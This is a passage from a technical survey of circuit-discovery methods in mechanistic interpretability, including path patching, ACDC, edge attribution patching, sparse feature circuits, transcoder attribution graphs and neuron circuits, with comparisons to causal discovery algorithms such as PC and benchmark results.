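Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, through direct and indirect routes together. Wang and colleagues separated the routes with path patching, which changes a head's output only for a chosen receiver. They first record all activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. They then rerun the clean prompt with head h set to its corrupted output and every other head frozen at its clean output, and store the resulting input to the receiver. Finally, they run the clean prompt again with the stored input patched into the receiver and let the later layers recompute. Freezing the other heads blocks every route from h to the receiver that passes through another head. The MLPs recompute throughout, so the measured effect includes routes through them.

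The search started at the logits, looking first for the heads that affect the output directly, then for the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input. This gave 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about each token to the next position |
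| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | give the same signal by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
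| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | contribute more once the name movers are gone |

To test what the S-inhibition heads transmit, Wang and colleagues patched them with outputs from prompts in which they had changed the names, swapped their positions, or both. The logit difference was approximately 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1, 0 or −1 if the signal about the name itself is correct, random or reversed. The model relies mainly on where the repeated name first occurred and less on which name it is. In ordinary prompts both signals point to the same name, so recordings alone would give little basis for comparing their effects.

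With every head outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. Circuit researchers call this share faithfulness, although it is unrelated to the faithfulness assumption in causal discovery. The circuit suggests that the model relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating "Mary" as well would confuse it. When they added a sentence that did so, the model preferred the subject on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The explanation covers only attention heads, though. The MLPs stayed intact in these tests, and the model fails at the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

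### Pruning edges automatically

Wang and colleagues did this search by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated it with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC starts with all the edges between the model's components (32,923 in GPT-2 small, if each head's inputs count separately) and visits the components from output to input. At each edge, it replaces the value passing along the edge with the value from the corrupted prompt, keeping all earlier deletions in place. It then uses the KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities are from the full model's. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge.

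Like ACDC, PC starts with every connection and deletes those that fail a test. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that the original version of PC can return different graphs depending on the order it processes the variables in. ACDC has the same weakness, and Conmy and colleagues found that the order of the heads affected their results on one task.

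PC tests for independence in recorded activations, whereas ACDC deletes an edge when corrupting it barely changes the model's output. ACDC therefore also removes real connections that the behaviour doesn't depend on. A hidden confounder cannot create a false edge in ACDC, because the experimenter sets the values that pass along each edge.

Redundancy also affects the two algorithms differently. When one feature copies another, PC can delete both of their edges to a third variable. ACDC deletes the first of two redundant inputs, then keeps the second because it has become necessary. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a one-layer transformer with a built-in OR gate, where ACDC found only one of the two inputs. Stable-PC, a later variant, removes PC's dependence on order by delaying updates to each variable's set of neighbours. If ACDC were similarly changed to test every edge against the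 intact network, it would lose both inputs of the gate.

On the indirect object task, one run of ACDC took eight minutes on a single GPU and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. It missed the negative name movers but found them with a much lower threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included several undocumented heads. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference instead of matching the full model's probabilities, it never found the negative name movers, because removing them increases the logit difference.

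ACDC's results depended heavily on the metric and on the activations patched in. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separates the edges of the hand-made circuit from all others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.87 with the KL divergence and corrupted activations, 0.59 with the logit difference, and 0.54 with the KL divergence and zeros instead of corrupted activations. They acknowledge that the hand-made circuit is an imperfect reference, because people may have included unnecessary edges and missed important ones. In the Bau Lab course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, David Bau values ACDC less for its algorithm than for the idea of automating circuit discovery and scoring the results against known circuits.

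### Estimating patches from gradients

ACDC needs at least one forward pass per edge. Attribution patching replaces those passes with a linear approximation. For an edge from component u to component v, edge attribution patching (EAP) computes

score(u → v) = (u(x′) − u(x)) · ∂L/∂v

where u(x) is the output of u on prompt x, and ∂L/∂v is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input of v, evaluated on the clean prompt. A forward pass on each prompt gives all the differences, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Exact patching of GPT-2 small takes tens of thousands of passes per pair of prompts, and EAP takes three. Since the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of edges, observational methods save much less compute against EAP than against exact patching.

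The approximation is poor where the output is flat near the clean prompt but changes further away. Conmy and colleagues' OR gate is a case of this:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

On the clean prompt a = b = 1, so the maximum is 0 and small changes to a or b don't affect it. Both gradients are therefore zero, and EAP misses both inputs. Exact patching of one input at a time also gives zero, so the linear approximation does not cause the error here.

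EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over Z points between the corrupted and the clean input:

score(u → v) = (u(x′) − u(x)) · (1/Z) Σₖ ∂L/∂v at x′ + (k/Z)(x − x′), for k = 1, …, Z

Here x and x′ are the vectors that represent the two prompts' tokens. In the OR gate, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each is 1 until they reach one half and 0 afterwards, so with Z = 5 each input receives a score of size 0.4. EAP-IG therefore finds both inputs, but it requires Z gradient computations instead of one. A second version interpolates the activations of each layer separately, which multiplies the number of gradient computations by the number of layers.

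### Heads that take over

The name movers have the largest direct effect on the output. To check for heads they had overlooked, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the ablated model showed that other heads had compensated. Some that had previously contributed little now raised the logit of "Mary", and one of the negative name movers, head 10.7, switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. Wang and colleagues selected the eight strongest of the previously minor heads as the backup name movers. They suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network, but they did not establish the cause.

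This is close to the earlier hand-worked example of cancelling paths. The name movers raise the logit difference directly, but their presence also keeps the backups from doing so. If an experimenter ablated the name movers on a random half of prompts, the logit difference would be nearly independent of which half a prompt was in, even though the name movers act on it directly. The faithfulness assumption rules out this kind of independence. Ordinary recordings would present a different difficulty, because the three name movers all copy the same name. Their outputs probably carry much the same information, so a test that conditions on two of them could miss the third's effect.

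In their survey, Mueller and colleagues use "preemption" for components that matter only after an earlier one is ablated, and they call for research on how common it is outside attention heads. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, explain preemption with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to make no difference. It does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. The title refers to the Hydra effect, which is what McGrath and colleagues (2023) called self-repair in language models after finding that later layers can compensate when one is ablated.

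Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the distortion in GPT-2 small. Corrupting the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, so the backups appeared more important. They then held some of the downstream heads at their clean values, so that those heads could not compensate, and averaged over many choices of which heads to hold. The effect of the name movers rose to 1.16, and the effect of the backups fell to 0.60.

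Pinning doesn't require knowing which heads are backups, but a thorough search would have to cover sets of heads, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Wang and colleagues had met the same problem when they tested whether their circuit was complete. They removed sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads revealed little difference. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to maximize the gap between the two, found sets that produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The full model therefore has components missing from the circuit that can produce much of the logit difference without those heads.

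Some later methods limit the search by assuming how heads interact. Chen and colleagues (2025), for example, assumed AND, OR and additive gates. Patching in both directions can tell AND gates from OR gates, because corrupting single heads reveals the inputs of an AND gate and restoring single heads reveals those of an OR gate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead train a sampler, JuntaLearner, which gives each head an adjustable score and draws sets of heads at every step, favouring those with higher scores. It corrupts each set, holds some downstream heads fixed, measures the loss of behaviour and raises the scores of heads in sets whose corruption disrupts the behaviour. The sets start large, to catch effects that need several heads at once, and shrink during training, which helps separate the heads that matter from those that were merely drawn with them.

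JuntaLearner was tested on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the measures were the share of a behaviour lost when the circuit was corrupted, and that share minus the average damage to other tasks. JuntaLearner beat EAP and EAP-IG on both, and did at least as well as exact patching of single heads. Starting with large sets of heads gave better scores on every model than training on single heads throughout. The benefit of pinning varied and was largest on Qwen3.

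### Scores on a shared benchmark

Comparisons like these depend on the tasks and measures that each group of researchers chooses. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to standardise both. A method ranks a model's edges, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1% of them up to all of them. For each circuit it computes

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

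where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means the model with every component corrupted. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve of f against circuit size and the line f = 1. It is 0 for a method whose circuits match the model at every size. A second measure, the area under the curve, rewards components that help with the task. The benchmark also includes a transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task. There, the score is the chance that a true edge ranks above a false one.

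| Method | GPT-2 small, distance | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance | Llama-3.1 8B, distance | Known circuit, higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over all edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | 0.74 |
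| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

All the distances in the table are for the indirect object task. Outside GPT-2 small, exact patching did worse than its approximations. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it was run on too few examples, because each one takes so long, and that testing edges separately is a poor way to predict the effect of removing many at once. The mask is learned over all edges together, but it didn't beat EAP-IG either.

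Of these methods, information flow routes is the closest to an observational one. It includes an edge when one component's output vector closely resembles another's input vector, without changing anything in the network. It did much better than chance on GPT-2 small but worse than a random ranking on Llama-3.1 8B. On the known circuit, it did as well as the input version of EAP-IG. Unlike a causal discovery algorithm, it doesn't test for independence or adjust for common causes, so we can't conclude from its failures how well PC or a sparse regression would do.

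These baselines date from April 2025. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that one untuned run of JuntaLearner had a better circuit-model distance on the benchmark's public test data than the circuits released with Matryoshka Attribution, another 2026 method. They also criticise the benchmark's measures for weighting the step from 50% to 51% of components as heavily as the step from 1% to 2%. Circuits are meant to be small, and nearly every ranking recovers the behaviour by 50%.

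### One circuit or several

All these methods average their scores over a set of prompts before selecting a circuit. If the model handles some prompts differently from others, the average could describe several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding, where the model has to recall, for example, which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and did worse than an empty circuit on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit recovered 60% on its own task and 12% on addition. A circuit from an equal mixture of prompts recovered 92% on addition and 70% on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% occurred in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the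 entity-binding circuit. A high score therefore does not show that a circuit represents one mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within a task and checked whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. For the indirect object task, 3 pairs transferred in both directions, 14 in only one, and 4 in neither. One-way transfer can mean either that one mechanism includes the other or that two different mechanisms overlap.

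Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, varied only how common the tokens were and reached a different conclusion, that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs. Their task was to copy a sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the model should predict D. They ran ACDC three times on each of five token distributions in five Pythia models, a family of open language models, and obtained 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, yet edges specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Even repeated runs on the same band returned different edges. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same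 procedure separated the two rules.

The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide this. Many keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the algorithm deleted. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The two studies agree where they overlap. Rai and colleagues also included a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. Their evidence for separate mechanisms comes from changes in sentence structure or in the position of the relevant item, which plausibly require a different computation. For example, the circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for recalling the first of several items recovered 93% of performance on that item but 27% on the eighth. The differences in edges are weaker evidence because the edges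 ACDC finds vary so much between runs. Pairs of circuits that transferred in neither direction shared a median of 45% of their combined edges, compared with 54% for pairs that transferred in both.

Observational methods pool prompts in the same way. Suppose y equals a on half of the prompts and b on the other half, where a and b are independent features with equal variance and a mean of zero. A regression on all the prompts assigns weights of 0.5 to both features, which is wrong for every prompt. If a raises y on one half and lowers it by the same amount on the other, its weight is zero. Pooling can also create false edges between features that are more active on the same kind of prompt, because the kind of prompt acts as a hidden confounder.

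Rai and colleagues address this by computing EAP-IG scores for each prompt separately, grouping prompts with similar scores, and finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and check whether the resulting circuits behave differently. This works because patching and its approximations give an effect for each prompt. A correlation can be computed only across many prompts, so an observational method would have to group the prompts by something else, such as their activations, before estimating edges.

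## Sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs

An attention head does many jobs, so a graph of heads doesn't show what information passes along each edge. Graphs of features are more specific, but they have far too many candidate edges to patch one at a time. Researchers instead calculate the edges from the network's gradients or weights. These methods don't infer edges from correlations across inputs, so copied features and cancelling effects cause them less trouble than they cause PC. Unrecorded causes remain a problem, though in a different form.

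### Feature circuits from gradients

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual streams of Pythia-70M. They wrote each activation as an exact sum:

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is an offset and ε(x) is the remainder x − x̂, which they call the error. Because the sum is exact, they could treat the features and the error as steps in the model's computation and take gradients through them. Each feature at each token position is a node, and so is each error vector.

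Marks and colleagues compared prompts such as "The teacher" (x) and "The teachers" (x′) to find which features help the model choose between "is" and "are". They defined m as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in m when they replace its value on x with its value on x′. Attribution patching underestimated these effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten points instead. They then kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold.

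An edge's effect is the part of the upstream node's effect that passes through the downstream node. For nodes in adjacent components, it is a product of three quantities:

effect(u → d) = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u(x′) − u(x))

Suppose u is a feature for singular nouns whose activation falls by 2 between x and x′. If each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d lowers m by 0.3, the edge's effect is (−0.3) × 0.5 × (−2) = 0.3. When u and d are in the residual streams of consecutive layers, some of u's effect on d passes through the attention and MLP features between them, and Marks and colleagues subtract that part. If 0.2 of the 0.5 came through an MLP feature, the direct edge's effect would be (−0.3) × 0.3 × (−2) = 0.18.

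PC separates direct from indirect influence by conditioning on the features in between, which fails when those features are copies of u. A gradient avoids this because it measures the effect of a small change to one feature while holding the others fixed. But these edge scores use only the slope at the clean prompt, so they can miss an edge where the output is flat near that prompt, as in the OR gate.

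Marks and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness with the same ratio as the MIB benchmark, but replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value. If the metric m is 4 in the full model, 1 with every node replaced by its average and 3.4 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8. They measured completeness by computing the same ratio after replacing the circuit's nodes with their averages and leaving the rest intact. A result near 0 means the remaining nodes cannot do the task without the circuit.

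On four kinds of sentence, a feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to recover half. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, but the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons. The comparison favours the features somewhat, because each error node counts as one node although it is a whole vector. Removing the residual-stream errors severely damaged performance. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, since early features respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences.

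One circuit, inspected by hand, handles verb agreement in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where a clause separates the subject from its verb. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

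### Removing unwanted features

Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to edit a classifier, in a procedure they call SHIFT. They trained the classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so no analysis of the labels could separate gender from profession.

SHIFT first finds the circuit behind the classifier's accuracy, which here contained 67 features. A person then looks at the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes, and decides whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 features irrelevant, many of them related to gender, and ablated them. As an optional last step, they retrained the edited classifier on the same data. They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

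| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The retrained classifier came close to one trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. SHIFT ablates nodes, however, so this result supports the choice of features but does not test the edges between them.

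### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The slopes in a feature circuit are approximate because the network between two features is nonlinear. In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* (2025), each edge is exact, but only within a model that stands in for the original. The paper builds these replacements for an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature reads the residual stream in one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

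a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, a(ℓ) the features' activations, ŷ(ℓ) the predicted MLP output, and E and D the encoder and decoder matrices. JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. When the largest transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for half the prompts in a set that excluded easy ones.

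To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct this replacement. They add the difference between each true MLP output and its prediction as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each head attends to each token, and the denominators in the normalisation steps. The corrected replacement reproduces the original model's activations and outputs on that prompt exactly, and its only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold of each feature. The edge from feature s to feature t is

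A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w adds up all the linear routes from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder row of t.

Take a residual stream with two dimensions, and let every normalisation denominator be 1. Feature s is in layer 2 at the token "Digital" and has an activation of 2. Per unit of activation, it writes (0.3, 0.1) in layer 2 and (0.1, 0.2) in layer 3, which add up to (0.4, 0.3). In layer 4, a head at a later token attends to "Digital" with weight 0.5 and copies what it reads. Feature t, in the MLP of layer 4 at that later token, has the encoder row (1, 0.5). Then

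w(s → t) = 0.5 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.275

A(s → t) = 2 × 0.275 = 0.55

The incoming edges of feature t add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose feature s contributes 0.55, other features contribute 0.40, and error nodes contribute 0.25, so the input is 1.20. If the threshold is 1, t has an activation of 1.20. Without s, the input would be 0.65, which is below the threshold, so the activation would be 0. The edge from s is therefore exact for the input of t, but it understates the effect of s on the activation, which is 1.20.

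The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has about 90% fewer nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

### Testing the graphs on the original model

A transcoder can predict an MLP's outputs correctly while using a different mechanism from the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original models and compared the effects with the graphs. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 would be expected if the model had added 9 to 9, which gives 18. By the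 same reasoning, inhibiting the features for the 9 should produce 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91.

In a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how the downstream features changed. These changes had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs implied. They also applied identical perturbations to the original and replacement models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

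These tests are less demanding than they may appear. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct edges are almost certain to pass, because the experiment adds the same vector that the edge describes and keeps attention frozen. Only effects that pass through other features test the graph. The rank correlation also ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed groups of features together, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output.

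### Linking features by direction

An attribution graph describes one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues define a virtual weight between two features as the product of the source's decoder vectors and the target's encoder row. These weights are the same for all prompts, so they could supply a general graph without any recordings. But because millions of features share one residual stream, nearly every pair has some virtual weight, and many of the largest positive weights connect features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. Recordings therefore help to select among the edges that the weights allow, although this filter misses features that prevent each other from becoming active.

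*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that compares only decoder directions. For each residual-stream feature in Gemma 2 2B, it finds the most similar direction in the previous layer's stream, in the attention output and in the MLP output. A close match only in the previous stream suggests that the feature was carried over unchanged, and a close match only in the MLP output suggests that the MLP created it. Close matches in both suggest that the MLP modified an existing feature. If there is no close match, the method doesn't explain where the feature came from. Linking the matches across layers produces a flow graph.

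Laptev and colleagues tested these links by removing a matched feature and checking whether its successor turned off. The successor turned off much more often when they removed the best match than when they removed a random choice among the top five. Some of this effect is geometric, because removing a vector from the stream also removes most of any feature that points the same way. They also used flow graphs to choose features for steering. Changing the linked features across several layers suppressed a topic more effectively than changing only the starting features.

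*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) measured how many edges this approach misses. The researchers selected 262,735 triples from recordings of Pythia-160M. Each triple had two source features, one from the stream after layer 7 and one from layer 8's MLP output, and a target feature in the stream after layer 8. They then removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 triples with a strong effect, neither source had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target. With a cutoff of 0.4, the share was 62.1%.

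Still, 70.2% of triples passed when the MLP feature and the target had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all triples. Similarity also did better in Gemma-3-4B, where it missed 53.6% of the strong effects among the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

Droste and colleagues attribute the misses to interactions in which the stream feature and the MLP feature produce the target together. Their main test removed only the MLP feature, so it doesn't establish that the stream feature was necessary. A simpler explanation may be that the cosine uses the target's decoder column, which can point in a different direction from its encoder row. The change in the target's score depends on the encoder row, because the MLP output goes directly into the stream that the target's encoder reads.

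*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one SAE feature matched a known direction with a cosine of 0.92 but was inactive on all 500 samples that contained only that direction. The same thing happened for 2 of 22 matches in a much better SAE, both with cosines above 0.9999.

### Influences that the graphs leave out

Error nodes represent whatever the SAE or transcoder failed to reconstruct. In the worked example, they contributed 0.25 to the input of t when s had an activation of 2. Suppose this ratio, 0.125 per unit of s, holds on average over many prompts, attention is constant, and all other inputs are uncorrelated with s. A regression of t's input on s would then give a weight of 0.275 + 0.125 = 0.40, and would attribute 0.80 of the input to s when its activation is 2. The attribution graph assigns 0.55 to s and 0.25 to the error nodes,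 because it takes the weight of s from the model's parameters, which the correlation between s and the error does not affect.

However, error nodes in attribution graphs have no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace an influence back past them. If changing s would also change the error, the graph omits that route from s to t. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens, and the rest began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they could trace 37%. In a request for malware disguised by odd spelling and capitalisation, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the graph did not show why the model refused. Marks and colleagues do calculate edges into their error nodes, so their circuits can include a path through an error, even though nobody can interpret the error itself.

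Cross-layer transcoders explain more than separate transcoders for each layer, partly because they shorten paths, but this can hide real steps. On a prompt about capitals, the separate transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but its causal structure is wrong if the original model passes the information along step by step.

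Features can also divide concepts in unhelpful ways. If a New York feature has absorbed part of a feature for US cities, a graph for a prompt about New York has no edge from the general feature, even if the network treats New York like any other city. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They grouped related features by hand to get around this, which is laborious and makes graphs harder to compare across prompts.

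Because attention is frozen, the graph also omits what causes a head to attend to one token rather than another. In the worked example, the head's attention weight of 0.5 scales the edge, but the graph doesn't include what made the head attend to "Digital". This omission matters most when choosing where to attend is the main computation. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". The intervention experiments also freeze attention, so they cannot reveal these missing causes.

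Attribution graphs include only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found features that represent being unable to answer, which the model suppresses when it recognises a name. The inactivity of these features helps explain why the model answers, but they don't appear in the graph unless a researcher adds them.

### How stable the edges are

In the worked example, t disappeared when its input fell below a threshold. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with TopK SAEs, which keep the k features with the highest encoder scores and set the rest to zero. Across five pairs of public SAEs on Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed the set of features selected by the next layer's SAE in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that entered or left the set accounted for most of the change in activations. Under the TopK rule, a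 feature can drop out because another feature's score rose, although neither affects the other inside the network.

A standard attribution graph assumes that the TopK rule keeps selecting the same features. Li measured the graph's error on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. On TopK SAEs for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error was 0.739. Li's margin graph adds the predicted changes to all the encoder scores and then selects the top k again, which reduced the error to 0.121. On a pair of SAEs that keep every positive score, the standard graph's error was 0.075, so the error comes largely from the TopK rule.

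The margin graph predicted feature activations more accurately than the standard graph, but it was worse at predicting the model's behaviour. On subject–verb agreement, Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The test held the reconstruction error fixed, but when features switch on or off, that error also changes and cancels part of their effect. Much of the switching therefore changes the dictionary's description of the activation but has little effect on the network.

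Exact recomputation was also faster in a typical case. Rerunning one layer for 48 interventions on an A100 GPU took 2.93 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3. For edges between neighbouring layers, a researcher may as well intervene rather than use the margin graph.

The graphs also depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. Li expressed the features of one SAE as combinations of features from a second SAE trained with a different seed. This reproduced 85% of the first SAE's graph between active features, measured by squared edge weights, when the second SAE's graph included all its features, but only 47% when it included just the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered most of the drop, so the two SAEs contain similar information but divide it differently between active and inactive features.

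Individual features can still have consistent effects across seeds. In an image encoder, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that ablating a feature and ablating its match from another seed often changed the output in the same way. The similarity of their decoder directions did not predict which matches would have similar effects.

### Neurons as the variables

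Using neurons as the variables avoids reconstruction errors, absorption and differences between SAE seeds. The obstacle had been the size of neuron circuits, such as the 1,500 neurons in Marks and colleagues' experiment. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, then mixes the results to produce its output. Arora and colleagues attribute the large circuits mostly to earlier comparisons using the coordinates of this mixed output instead of the hidden neurons. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

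Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which freezes attention patterns, normalisation denominators and part of each neuron's nonlinear function, then takes one backward pass through the resulting linear model. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete, which closed the remaining gap with SAE circuits. They evaluated the circuits on the original model, so the freezing affected only which neurons they selected. Because RelP freezes the attention patterns, the selection still doesn't account for what determines them.

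However, a small circuit may not be unique. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each. The main experiment used two-step questions, such as one that requires going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from a question about the first step alone. This usually changed the model's preference from the final answer ("Paris") to the intermediate one ("France"). Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did this.

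The full group was rarely necessary. In Qwen3-1.7B, between one and six neurons were enough, depending on the question. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference on 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. These counts include only questions on which the full group of 12 neurons worked, and only subsets of that group, so there may be alternatives outside it. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, perhaps because a smaller change was then enough. Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

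The choice of intervention can matter as much as the choice of neurons. In a simpler task about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other questions had almost no effect, because these neurons had nearly the same activation on every question. The model depends on their usual activations, but they don't seem to carry information about the particular city. A regression on recorded activations would have almost no variation from which to estimate their effect, even if setting them to zero changed the output a lot.

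## Predicting later activity from earlier activity in a microprocessor and in Pythia-160M

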